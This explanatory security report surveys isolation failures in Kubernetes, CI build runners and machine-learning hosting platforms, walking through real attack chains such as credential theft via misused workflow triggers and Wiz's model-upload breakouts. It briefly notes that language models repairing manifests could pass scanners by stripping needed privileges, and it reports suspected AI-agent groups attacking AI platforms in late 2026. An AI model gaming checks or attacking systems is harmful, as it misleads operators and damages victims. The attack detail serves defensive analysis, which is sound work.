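An engineer may share the host's process namespace for an hour to debug a broken program, but a monitoring agent needs permanent access to the host. In *Security Misconfigurations in Open Source Kubernetes Manifests*, Rahman, Shamim and colleagues give the example of a log collector that runs on every node and shares each node's network.

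### What operators say about their mistakes

For *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (2018), Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues interviewed six system operators and then surveyed 221 others in the summer of 2017. Of those surveyed, 77% admitted making a security misconfiguration. The share rose to 89% when the researchers showed them a list of specific mistakes. About 31% said that at least one of their own misconfigurations had led to a security incident.

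These figures cover more than isolation, since the list included weak passwords and missing updates. The survey also wasn't specifically about containers. The researchers recruited people through mailing lists, professional blogs and social media, so operators with an interest in the subject may be overrepresented.

The most common explanations for misconfiguration were a lack of knowledge (seen by 79% of respondents), one person having sole responsibility for a system (77%) and insufficient quality assurance (73%). Fewer blamed unqualified leadership (39%) or financial decisions (31%), although both had come up often in the interviews. A former database administrator said that under pressure to finish a new system, "getting it working is usually more important than figuring out which switches are there".

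Rahman's study incidentally shows how easily someone can overlook a dangerous setting. Two of the researchers separately examined 1,796 manifests, the files that specify what Kubernetes runs and with which settings. One researcher, who had two years' experience with Kubernetes, missed five of the eleven types of misconfiguration because they didn't know the settings existed. The five were the Docker socket mount, dangerous capabilities and three ways of sharing the host's namespaces.

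### Weak settings in public files

Rahman and colleagues then scanned 2,039 manifests from 92 open-source projects and found 1,051 misconfigurations. More than half (612) were unencrypted web connections, and another 219 were user names, passwords or tokens written into the file. Only 57, or about 5%, were settings such as privileged mode, a mounted Docker socket or a shared host namespace. The total is therefore much larger than the number of settings that could let code reach the host. Some of the manifests may also never have run in production.

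*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) reports similar results from a larger, more recent sample. Three scanners found 14,375 misconfigurations in 10,000 configuration files from GitHub, and 1.5% of them were high severity. The paper also misreports a 2021 industry survey, cited by Rahman, in which 94% of practitioners had experienced Kubernetes security incidents of any cause. It attributes the figure to Rahman's own study and describes the incidents as production incidents caused by misconfiguration.

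Network settings may be worse than these scans suggest. *Inside Job* (2025) reports 634 network misconfigurations in 287 open-source Kubernetes applications, most of which existing tools couldn't detect. An intruder who has taken over one container can use such mistakes to reach others in the cluster. The researchers reported the problems to the organisations responsible, and more than thirty applications now have fixes.

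Images can leak credentials as well. In *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023), Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues analysed 337,171 images and found secrets in 8.5% of them. These secrets included 52,107 private keys and 3,158 keys for online services. Many people published private keys without realising it. About 30% of the private keys came from build steps that installed an SSH server, a program for remote logins. The installation automatically creates a key that should be unique to one machine, but everyone who downloads the image gets the same one.

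In October 2022, 275,269 machines on the internet were using 740 of the leaked private keys to prove their identity. An attacker with such a key can impersonate the machine but can't necessarily log in to it. The leaked keys for online services are a more direct way past an isolation boundary, and 1,213 of them appeared to be for Amazon's cloud. For ethical reasons, Dahlmanns and colleagues didn't test whether these worked.

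### How five reasonable changes can open a boundary

Configuration drift occurs when a running system gradually departs from its intended settings. Suppose a company runs a service on Kubernetes that turns invoices from its own software into PDF files. At first, the service's pod has no service-account token and can connect only to the website and the document store. Its namespace is set to the "baseline" pod-security level, which forbids privileged pods and host mounts.

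| Change | Who makes it and why | Why the host is still safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customers can upload their own documents | The product team, because customers asked for it | A malicious document might take over the container, but it has no token and can't reach the API server |
| 2. The pod can connect to the whole internal network | The network team, because the document store's address keeps changing | The API server is now within reach, but the pod has no token |
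| 3. The namespace's security level becomes "privileged" | The platform team, because a new monitoring agent has to read the host's files | The service's own pod hasn't changed |
| 4. The pod receives a token | A developer, so that the service can read its settings from the cluster | The token's account can only read those settings |
| 5. The account can create pods | Another developer, so that large documents get their own pods | It isn't |

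After the fifth change, a customer uploads a document that exploits a flaw in the PDF software. The namespace no longer forbids pods with the host's file system attached, so the attacker's code uses the token to create one and takes control of the node.

Reversing any one of the five changes would have stopped this attack, so all five count as causes under the necessary-cause rule. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI similarly concluded that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine into a security gap.

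### Why weak settings stay

Operators often mean to loosen a setting only temporarily. An engineer might turn on privileged mode during an outage and plan to turn it off the following week. By then the service works, and turning the mode off could break it again. Someone who joins the team later may not know why the mode is on or whether anything still depends on it.

Ghorab's study provides some evidence that weak permissions last longer than other mistakes. It followed 73 projects in the official collection for Helm, a tool that packages Kubernetes settings for reuse, as they moved from an early "incubator" stage to a "stable" one. Developers fixed 72 of the 336 misconfigurations in the early versions and introduced 21 new ones. They corrected 55% of the problems with resource limits and health checks, but only 16% of those with access and privileges. A likely reason is that a missing memory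 limit can crash a service, while an unnecessary privilege causes no visible fault.

Rahman's team found no relation between a manifest's age and whether it contained a misconfiguration, although longer manifests were more likely to have one.

Deliberate efforts to improve security may not last. In Dietrich's survey, 71% of operators said their organisation's security had improved after someone discovered a misconfiguration, but several added that planned changes never happened or were later reversed.

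Copying spreads weak settings to new systems. Developers publish Helm packages for others to install, so a risky setting in one package can end up in many clusters. Tutorials have the same effect. One operator told Dietrich and colleagues about online instructions with a command that gives every user full access to every file in a folder. He said that nobody with enough experience would do this, but beginners have little reason to doubt instructions that work.

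Unclear ownership makes weak settings harder to remove. In the invented example, four groups each made a sensible change to the part they managed, but none was responsible for checking the combination. Open-source projects can have a similar problem. Rahman's team reported 242 misconfigurations to developers and got answers about only ten, six of which the developers agreed were problems. One developer dismissed a report because it seemed to come from a bot. Others may have ignored reports for the same reason, so the lack of answers doesn't prove that nobody was responsible for the files.

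### What automated checks catch

Many companies scan manifests before deploying them. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten scanners on 241 manifests, each with one deliberate mistake. The mistakes covered 79 security recommendations, and a scanner got credit for a recommendation if it caught at least one violation of it. Even so, the best scanner got credit for only 54% of the recommendations, and the worst for 24%. The tests used each scanner's standard rules, so an operator who adds custom rules could catch more mistakes.

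The scanners were most useful for a pod's own settings, where the best one covered 25 of 33 recommendations. They covered a smaller share of the recommendations for account permissions (at most 12 of 26) and network rules (at most 2 of 5), and none detected a missing pod-security label on a namespace. Three of the five changes in the invented example were in these areas that the scanners covered less well.

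Scanners also rate the same mistake differently. For a container whose main file system isn't read-only, severity ratings ranged from 0.1 to 9.5 out of 10. An operator with hundreds of warnings could fix this one first or last, depending on the scanner.

In Krieger's test, Snyk and kube-score, two of the three scanners used in Ghorab's study, covered only 28% and 25% of the recommendations. Using several scanners together helps, but Ghorab's study probably still missed many misconfigurations, and its severity ratings would have been different with other tools.

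Ghorab and colleagues also tested whether language models could repair the files. GPT-5.4, the best of the six models, fixed 44% of the misconfigurations when it received only the file and 91% when it also received a description of the problem. Adding a program that enforces Kubernetes' formatting rules raised this to 98.6%. But the researchers counted a repair as successful if the file was valid and the scanners no longer flagged it, without checking whether the application still worked. A model could pass by removing privileged mode from a build container that can't build anything without it, and the operator would probably turn the mode back on.

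Policy enforcement happens later, when someone asks the cluster to create or change something, so it can stop a dangerous request that never appeared in a scanned file. Before the third change in the invented example, Pod Security Admission would have rejected the attacker's pod. But it doesn't check network rules or account permissions, and anyone who can edit the namespace's label can lower the security level it enforces.

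Drift detection compares the running system with its approved files, so it can find a setting that an engineer changed by hand during an outage and forgot to restore. One engineer told Rahman and colleagues that their scanner should also examine live clusters, because a cluster's settings can differ from its manifests. *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Kubernetes Environments* describes a test that scanned both the files and the running cluster, using ten deliberately unsafe manifests on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Scanning both gave a broader view of the risks, and the study recommends checking both continuously.

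But drift detection would not flag the invented PDF service if each team had recorded its change in the approved files, because the cluster would match those files. To catch the problem, a tool would have to detect that code in the pod can reach the API server, that the pod's token can create pods, and that the namespace accepts host mounts. It would also have to repeat the check after every change to any of these settings, including changes by teams that don't know the PDF service exists.

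## How have build servers that run untrusted code been compromised?

Like the invented PDF service, a build server handles material from strangers while holding credentials that an attacker could use to do serious damage. These servers, called CI runners, automatically build and test submitted code. They often publish the finished software too, so they need keys to cloud accounts and to package registries, the public libraries from which other developers download it.

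A runner that publishes software must hold the credentials to do so, whereas most sandboxes can work without any secrets. An attacker whose code runs on the runner may have no reason to attack the host, because the credentials are already inside the sandbox.

Most of the known cases involve GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. A project keeps its code in a repository, along with files called workflows that list its automated jobs. A job can run the project's own commands or ready-made components, called actions, that other people maintain.

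GitHub's hosted runners are normally virtual machines that it creates for one job and then deletes. Code on a hosted Linux runner can become root without a password, but this matters less than it would elsewhere because the machine runs no other jobs. A self-hosted runner is a machine that the project supplies, often because its jobs need special hardware or access to an internal network. By default, it stays in use after a job ends, so a program that one job leaves running can spy on the next job. Some teams also loosen a runner's restrictions so it can build container images.

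The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, recommends never using self-hosted runners with public repositories. Anyone can propose a change to a public repository, and the runner may execute the proposed code.

### How triggers decide who sees the secrets

An outsider usually proposes a change by copying the repository (the copy is called a fork), editing the copy and opening a pull request, which asks the maintainers to accept the edit. Maintainers want to test the change before they spend time reading it. Each workflow lists the events that start it, and the choice of events determines whether the outsider's code can reach the project's secrets.

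GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains that when a pull request from a fork starts a workflow through the ordinary trigger, pull_request, the workflow has read-only permissions and no secrets. A similar trigger, pull_request_target, is meant for jobs that need more access, such as adding a label to the pull request. It runs the project's own version of the workflow, with the project's secrets. This is safe if the workflow never runs the outsider's files, but if it downloads and builds the proposed code, that code runs with access to the secrets.

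GitHub (2026) describes this as one of the most common vulnerable patterns in its users' workflows. It is a misconfiguration under the definitions used here, because the trigger works as documented but the maintainer has used it for the wrong purpose.

How much a thief can do depends on the type of credential stolen. GitHub automatically gives every job a token that works only on that job's repository and expires when the job ends. An attacker can still exploit this token by sending it to a server that uses it within a fraction of a second. A classic personal access token is much more dangerous, because it gives access to every repository its owner can reach. GitHub tells users never to put one in a workflow, but maintainers sometimes do when the job's own token can't do what they need.

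### Codecov and CircleCI

Codecov measures how much of a program its developers' tests cover. In 2021 its customers' runners routinely downloaded a script from Codecov and ran it during builds. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that an attacker found a key to the company's Google storage in one of its public Docker images. Images are built in layers, so a file deleted in a later step can remain in an earlier layer. The attacker used the key to add one line to the script. That line sent each runner's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys, to an outside server.

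Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reports that the changes to the script began on January 31, 2021, and that the malicious version was online during 108 separate periods. On April 1 a customer found that the script's checksum, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, didn't match the one Codecov had published. MSSP Alert's *Codecov Cyberattack Details, Status Updates* (2021) cites a Reuters figure of up to 29,000 affected customers. Fewer may have lost secrets, since that happened only if a customer's runner downloaded the script during one of those periods and held secrets. The attack succeeded because of a leaked credential and customers' trust in a third-party script, and it didn't involve the runners' isolation.

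An intruder stole customers' secrets from CircleCI, which runs builds for other companies, without attacking a runner. CircleCI (2023) traces the theft to malware that infected an engineer's laptop on December 16, 2022. The malware stole a session cookie, which proves that a user has already logged in, so the intruder didn't need to pass two-factor authentication. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for live systems, and on December 22 the intruder used the engineer's access to copy customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the intruder took the encryption keys from a running program.

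A customer reported suspicious activity a week later, and on January 4, 2023, CircleCI told all its customers to replace their secrets. By the time CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported break-ins to other systems. As in the vCenter takeovers, the intruder came in from the management side, using an employee's credential with broad access.

### The PyTorch demonstration

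In August 2023 the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan reported that they could have tampered with releases of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. PyTorch had connected self-hosted runners to its public repository. It also appeared to use GitHub's default approval rule, which required a maintainer to approve test runs only from first-time contributors.

The researchers became contributors by correcting a typo. The code in their next pull request ran without approval and installed a second copy of GitHub's runner program, which they controlled from their own account. Security software was unlikely to flag it because the same program was already running on the machine.

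Their pull request had no access to secrets, but the machine that ran it stayed in use afterward. The researchers waited for a more privileged job and copied its token from the disk. They used such tokens to delete the logs of their own activity, rename a release and start a workflow on one of GitHub's hosted runners. That workflow had two personal access tokens, which gave access to more than 93 repositories. The researchers also took Amazon keys that allowed them to upload PyTorch releases.

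SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks* describes the possible result as a massive supply-chain compromise, but the researchers stopped before changing any software that users would download. The isolation between one job and the next failed because nobody reset the machine.

Khan had already found the same weakness in the repository where GitHub prepares the software for its hosted runners. He calls it a "misconfiguration vulnerability" in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (2023) and says GitHub paid him $20,000. GitHub recommends against self-hosted runners on public repositories.

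### From one token to 23,000 repositories

In March 2025 an attacker planted malicious code in tj-actions/changed-files, an action that more than 23,000 repositories used. Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, traced the attack back through two other projects, reviewdog and SpotBugs:

1. On November 28, 2024, a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that finds programming errors, had trouble with a build and added a personal access token to the workflow.
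2. The workflow used pull_request_target. On December 6 the attacker opened a pull request that altered a script the build ran, and stole the token.
3. On March 11, 2025, the attacker used the token to give a new account access to another SpotBugs repository. Two minutes later, that account added a workflow that collected all the repository's secrets. One was the personal token of somebody who also maintained a project called reviewdog.
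4. The attacker used this second token to change a reviewdog action.
5. The tj-actions project ran that action indirectly in its own builds, which exposed a third personal token. The attacker then used it to change tj-actions/changed-files.

The last two steps worked because most workflows refer to an action by a tag, a version label such as "v1". Anyone with write access can move a tag to different code, and every workflow that uses the tag runs the new code the next time it starts. In this case, the new code copied secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the build log, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

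The attacker had first targeted the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and obtained a token that allowed changes to one of its repositories. The wider attack began less than two hours later. Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack on it did no damage.

Only 218 repositories leaked secrets, according to an analysis by the security firm Endor Labs that SecurityWeek reported, and most of those secrets were tokens that expired when the job ended. The 23,000 figure counts exposed repositories, so it greatly overstates the harm.

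CISA (2025) added the tj-actions and reviewdog compromises to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, each with a CVE number. But the attacker inserted the malicious code with stolen tokens, and the chain of attacks began with a misconfigured workflow. Anyone who uses the catalogue to count software flaws will include both compromises.

### Worms and planted workflows

Attackers later automated the theft and reuse of credentials. In late 2025, malicious packages began to spread themselves through npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. An npm package can include a script that runs when someone installs it. The malware used such scripts to steal credentials from developers' computers and runners, then used any publishing rights it found to infect the victim's own packages. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) describes an August 2026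 wave of one such worm, Shai-Hulud, that began with one compromised GitHub account and reached hundreds of packages. The worm depends on trust in third-party packages and on credentials that can publish without further approval.

Attackers used Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner, to spread malware in March 2026. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer Aqua Security, explains that attackers stole a privileged token in late February through a misconfiguration in the project's GitHub workflows. Snyk's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* identifies the misconfiguration as another misuse of pull_request_target. Aqua replaced its credentials around March 1 but missed some. On March 19 the attackers used the credentials Aqua had missed to move 75 or 76 of the Trivy action's tags to malicious code (Aqua gives both numbers) and release an infected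 version of the scanner.

The infected action stole secrets before running the normal scan, so the results looked normal. On GitHub's runners, it gained root access and read secrets from the runner program's memory. On self-hosted runners, it searched more than 50 locations for keys and also tried to query the cloud metadata service. If it couldn't reach the attackers' server, it tried to upload the data to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. A filter on outgoing traffic wouldn't have stopped that upload if it allowed GitHub, which builds normally require.

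TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, was compromised even though it had better protection than most projects. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that every maintainer used two-factor login and that the project kept no lasting npm credential to steal. On May 11, 2026, an attacker opened a pull request that started a pull_request_target workflow. The attacker's code couldn't publish anything from that workflow, but it could write to a cache, a store of files that the project's workflows share to save time. When TanStack's own release job loaded those files, the malicious code took the job's identity token from the runner's memory. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) says the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes.

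The attack reached Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, the same day. Mandiant investigated and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

Other attackers used stolen accounts to add malicious workflows. The Megalodon campaign affected more than 5,500 repositories in May, according to ThaiCERT's *Megalodon Supply Chain Attack Impacts More Than 5,500 GitHub Repositories* (2026). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine (2026) that some of the planted workflows stayed inactive until the attacker started them remotely. A victim who replaced the stolen credentials but left the workflow in place would expose the new ones too.

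The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) describes a larger campaign that began on October 7 and used more than 500 accounts. Another followed on November 10, using 4,837 stolen accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to Zorz's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). The malware, wfx-loot, ran in more than 1,800 of them, or about 3%. About one in six test requests went to a repository that the account's owner could edit but didn't own.

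The wfx-loot malware can keep its access to a victim's cloud accounts even after the victim replaces every stolen secret. It can change an Amazon role so that any Amazon customer's account may use it, and can make the victim's Azure account accept logins from the infected repository's workflows. These cloud settings remain until somebody finds and reverses them.

### How the secrets got out

In every case except CircleCI, the build system was configured to run the code that obtained the secrets. None of the accounts describes code escaping from a runner to its host or exploiting a flaw in the software that isolates the runner.

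| Case | What failed | How the attacker got the secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Codecov, 2021 | A leaked key and trust in a third-party script | Customers' builds ran the altered script |
| CircleCI, 2022 | The scope of an engineer's access | The intruder copied them from CircleCI's databases |
| PyTorch, 2023 (demonstration) | Isolation between jobs on a reused runner | A pull request left a program running |
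| tj-actions, 2025 | A misused trigger, broad personal tokens and trust in third-party actions | Builds ran the altered actions |
| npm worms, from late 2025 | Trust in packages and the scope of publishing credentials | Installation scripts ran automatically |
| Trivy, 2026 | A misused trigger, credentials that Aqua failed to replace and trust in a third-party action | Builds ran the altered action |
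| TanStack, 2026 | A misused trigger and a shared cache | The release job loaded the attacker's files |
| wfx-loot, 2026 | Stolen accounts with write access | Builds ran steps that those accounts had added |

A stronger virtual machine around the runner would not have prevented these thefts. However, the cases aren't a random sample, because outside researchers can examine the traces left by attacks on public projects, while an escape inside a private build service might never become public.

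### What three common defences would have stopped

Short-lived identity tokens replace stored secrets. GitHub explains that a workflow can present a token identifying itself to a cloud service or package registry, which then authorises the job. Such tokens would have helped CircleCI's customers most, because a thief who copied the database would have found few keys that still worked. CircleCI recommended such tokens after the breach. A short-lived key to Codecov's storage would probably have expired before anyone found it in the image.

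Tokens that expired with each job would also have disrupted the longer attacks. The SpotBugs token was still valid three months after its theft, and the Trivy attackers returned after more than two weeks. Expiry would have forced both sets of attackers to act at once or break in again. The npm worms would have found fewer publishing credentials to reuse.

TanStack already used identity tokens, but they didn't stop the attack because the malicious code ran inside the job that was allowed to publish. Identity tokens would have been of limited use against the PyTorch researchers and wfx-loot for the same reason. Someone who can change what a trusted workflow runs can have it request a new token, unless the cloud service accepts requests only from a protected branch of the repository.

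Pinning means specifying the exact version of a component, usually by a hash calculated from its contents, instead of a tag that somebody can move. It would have protected most users of the tj-actions and Trivy actions, because the attackers moved existing tags to malicious code. But pinning an action isn't enough if that action uses another one by tag, as happened with reviewdog. Codecov's customers could protect themselves in a similar way by verifying the script's checksum before running it, which is how one of them discovered the attack.

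Pinning also keeps out newly infected npm packages, including TanStack's, until someone updates to them. Waiting a few days before updating gives researchers time to find the malware. The infected Trivy scanner, for example, was available for a little over three hours. Since July 2026, GitHub's automatic update tool has waited three days by default, except for security fixes. Neither pinning nor waiting would have helped CircleCI or PyTorch, or stopped wfx-loot from editing a project's own workflows.

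Single-use runners would have stopped the PyTorch researchers from waiting for a privileged job on the same machine, and would have left the Trivy malware fewer old credentials to find on self-hosted runners. They would have done little in the other cases, where the theft happened during a single job or away from the runner. TanStack's cache let the attacker's files pass from one job to another even if each job ran on a new machine.

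GitHub changed several defaults after these attacks. In June 2026, it blocked its standard download action from fetching a fork's code under the triggers that attackers most often exploit, unless the maintainer overrides the block. That month it also limited workflows with less trusted triggers to read-only access to the shared cache. These changes would probably have blocked the first two steps of the TanStack attack. In May, GitHub had also introduced an optional npm setting that holds each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This could have stopped the malicious versions even after the token theft. The wfx-loot campaign came five months after the June changes, but it started from stolen accounts that already had permission to edit the workflows.

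## How has isolation failed on machine-learning platforms?

Machine-learning platforms share a basic problem with build servers because both run strangers' code on machines that hold other people's data and credentials. A customer uploads a model, and the platform runs it to answer requests sent over the internet. The customer's code can be harder to notice than code in a pull request because it may arrive inside the model.

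A model consists mainly of numbers, but some file formats can also store instructions. PyTorch users often save models in pickle, a format for Python objects, and a pickle file can run commands as soon as a program loads it. Customers have even more freedom when they train a model, since they normally supply the training program.

Machine-learning platforms usually run many customers' jobs on one cluster. Most models also need a graphics card, which a container can use only if it has driver files that match the host's. A program with host privileges has to add these files as each container starts, which gives attackers another target.

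### What Wiz researchers demonstrated in 2024

Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz signed up for three platforms as ordinary customers and tried to reach other customers' data. They reported their findings to each company before publishing them.

Wiz researchers copied the public model GPT-2, changed it to open a remote command line when it loaded, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model. Hugging Face scans pickle files for malicious code, but at the time it still ran files it had marked as dangerous. When the researchers sent the model a request, they got a command line in a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service.

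The pod could obtain its node's cloud credentials from the node's metadata service. Amazon's tools can exchange these for a Kubernetes token, but only if the request includes the cluster's name. The researchers found the name in a label on the cluster's machines, which the node's role could read by default. They then used the token to list the cluster's pods and read secrets that could have given them access to other customers' data.

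The steps described in Wiz's article used only a credential and a network connection that the platform allowed, although the article also mentions "container escape techniques". Wiz calls the open metadata service a common misconfiguration or insecure default, and recommends version 2 of the service with a hop limit.

The researchers also tested Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small applications. Their code could do little once an application was running, so they ran it during the build stage instead. From there it could connect to an internal registry of many customers' images and download or overwrite all of them.

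Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues and more strictly separated the areas where models run. It considered banning pickle files but continued to accept them, with warnings, because many people used them. It encourages users to switch to Safetensors, a safer format developed by one of its employees. Hugging Face had recently begun using Wiz's security products, so neither company was a neutral judge of the repairs.

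Replicate, another model-hosting company, had blocked some of the easier attacks. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers' container didn't run in privileged mode and had no service-account token. But it shared a network namespace with another container in the same pod, and two of its capabilities let it read and create raw network traffic.

The researchers could therefore see the other container's unencrypted connection to Redis, a database that Replicate used as a queue for customers' requests. They didn't have the password, but the other container had already logged in, so they inserted their own commands into its connection. To avoid touching real customers' data, they targeted a request from a second account of their own. They redirected the request's notifications to their own server, which received the prompt and the model's answer and could change the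 answer. Wiz reported the problem in January 2024 and says Replicate fixed it promptly and that no customer data was compromised.

SAP AI Core, which businesses use to train and run models, let customers run their own code but strictly limited that code's network access. A program called Istio enforced the limits from a second container in each pod. SAP also rejected dangerous pod settings, such as running as root, but Wiz's *SAPwned* describes two that SAP overlooked.

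One setting let the containers in a pod see each other's processes, which exposed Istio's access token. The other let customers choose the user ID their code ran under. The researchers chose 1337, the ID Istio used for itself. Istio's traffic rules didn't apply to that ID, so their code could connect to the internal network without restriction.

Several services on that network required no password. Six shared file stores held data such as customers' code and training data. The researchers also found Tiller, the server component of an old version of Helm. By default, Tiller accepts commands from anyone who can connect. They used it to install a pod with full administrative rights over the cluster. Those rights let them read the cloud credentials that customers had stored with SAP, and they confirmed this by retrieving their own.

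Wiz reported the first problem to SAP on January 25, 2024, and SAP fixed it about three weeks later. By February 28 the researchers had found two more flaws that bypassed the fix, and SAP finished repairing everything on May 15. Wiz says no customer data was compromised in this case either.

Wiz calls these problems vulnerabilities, and a customer could reasonably agree, since only the platforms could fix them. Under this report's definitions, most were misconfigurations or insecure defaults, because the underlying software worked as designed but the platforms' engineers had left it insecurely configured. Wiz says it reviewed several leading AI services but doesn't say how many, so the three cases don't show how common such mistakes were.

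### Software flaws beneath the container

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit lets containers use the company's graphics cards. It uses hooks, small programs that run on the host during container setup. In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a flaw in one of these hooks, CVE-2025-23266, that let a malicious container gain root access to the host.

The flaw involved LD_PRELOAD, an environment variable that can make a program load a chosen code file when it starts. An image can normally set this variable only for programs in its own container, but the toolkit's hook also used the image's value while running with the host's privileges. An attacker could exploit this in three lines by putting malicious code in an image and naming the file in LD_PRELOAD. The hook would then load the code when the platform started the container.

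Wiz attributes the flaw to a "subtle misconfiguration" in how the toolkit handles hooks. This report counts it as a software flaw because the mistake was in NVIDIA's product rather than an operator's settings. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also describes it as a vulnerability in the hooks in its entry *CVE-2025-23266* and lists a severity score of 9 out of 10.

The Hacker News (2025) reports Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. As with the runc flaws, the danger was greatest for platforms that run customers' images. An attacker who became root on a shared machine could steal or alter the data and models of every customer using it.

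MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* shows that CISA found no exploitation of the flaw on July 18, 2025. That was only a day after Wiz published the details, so the CVE record is a weak guide to whether criminals have used it.

Researchers have used a software flaw to escape from a container on Replicate, a working AI platform. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025), a conference presentation on Wiz's research, describes the flaw, which was unknown at the time, affected many cloud providers and was one that anyone who controlled a container image could exploit. The researchers reached the host's file system, where they found the password to a central Redis queue. They could have read and changed other customers' prompts and results.

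Two demonstrated attacks reached Replicate's queue, one through a shared network namespace and the other through a zero-day vulnerability. Both could have harmed other customers because they shared the queue. Separate queues with separate passwords would have limited both attacks, including the zero-day attack, which no update could yet prevent.

### Is an open Ray cluster misconfigured or vulnerable?

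Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines. Users submit jobs, which can contain any command, through a web interface that for years didn't require a password. Anyscale, which develops Ray, said this was safe because Ray was meant to run only on a trusted network. It wrote in Ray's documentation that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster".

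Others registered Ray's missing password as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's developers disputed it and didn't issue a fix. According to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, most scanning tools didn't report the problem because of its disputed status, so many teams never learned that they were exposed. By March 2024, Oligo had found that criminals had taken over thousands of Ray servers, mined cryptocurrency and stolen credentials. Oligo called the campaign ShadowRay.

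*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also from Oligo, describes a later, larger campaign of attacks in November 2025 that may have begun as early as September 2024. To find servers that would run their commands, the attackers first sent many Ray servers a harmless job that contacted an address they controlled. They then used Ray's own scheduler to install mining software on every machine in a victim's cluster. Some infected clusters searched for other open Ray servers and attacked them.

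One victim's cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another server exposed 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. The attackers also found database passwords in the settings of running jobs. After GitLab removed the account that distributed their malware, they moved to GitHub. GitHub also removed their account, and they opened a new one within two hours.

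Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were honeypots, and the researchers don't say how many of the others the attackers had taken over.

The latest known attack took place in late October 2026. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports that an attacker submitted jobs through an exposed part of Ray, later gained root access and installed mining software. The attacker also replaced the NVIDIA library that monitoring tools rely on, so a busy graphics card appeared idle and at a normal temperature. The article doesn't give the number of systems affected.

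Security organisations classify these attacks differently. MITRE lists the first ShadowRay campaign as exploitation of a vulnerability. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed", although they also call the problem a flaw. Every ShadowRay victim would count under software flaws if cases were sorted by CVE number, but under misconfiguration if they were sorted by whether the software worked as designed.

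Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, writes for Anyscale that Ray 2.52.0 introduced secret-token authentication in November 2025. Before then, operators had to block outside connections or put another program in front of Ray to check logins. Anyone who left the port open to the internet had ignored the developers' instructions, so these cases count as misconfigurations here. But the developers had made one network setting the only barrier between a stranger and the whole cluster.

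Token authentication is still optional in newer versions and is off by default, which is insecure. Anyscale said in August 2026 that it was working to change this default.

Ray has also had an undisputed flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which let a malicious website run commands on a developer's computer that was running Ray. Ray tried to block requests from web browsers by checking how the sender identified itself, but a website could change that information in Firefox and Safari. The attacker also had to trick the browser into treating the website and the local Ray service as the same site. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw.

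CISA added this flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on August 17, 2026. According to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, US federal agencies had until August 20 to install the update or stop using Ray. The listing is evidence of attacks on this flaw only. Anyone who installed the update but left an unprotected Ray port open would still be exposed to the ShadowRay attacks.

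Most of the known attackers came in from the internet, so they didn't have to escape from anything. But Saglam warns that every machine and service on the trusted network is in effect allowed to submit work to Ray. If a platform runs a stranger's model in a container that can connect to an unprotected Ray port, the model's code can take over the cluster with an ordinary job request.

### Criminal attacks on AI platforms in late 2026

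Criminals have also attacked companies that host models and AI applications. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine such companies that disclosed incidents in October 2026. Several of the companies suspected groups of AI agents. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that vendors had disclosed another twenty related incidents by November 23.

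Many of the attackers wanted access to language models, which they could resell while the victim paid the bill. They searched the platforms for environment variables containing customers' keys. Attackers used one stolen key for Amazon's AI service to make about 800,000 requests in thirty hours before someone disabled it.

Fireworks AI, Lightning AI and Zeabur blamed stolen or misused credentials. Railway suspected that the attackers had gained extra privileges in its build system, while Warp pointed to an outside supplier and OpenCode to an old system. Most investigations were unfinished when Read and McCarthy wrote, so these explanations may change. None of the companies mentioned an escape through a flaw in a container runtime, although Railway's description is too vague to rule one out.

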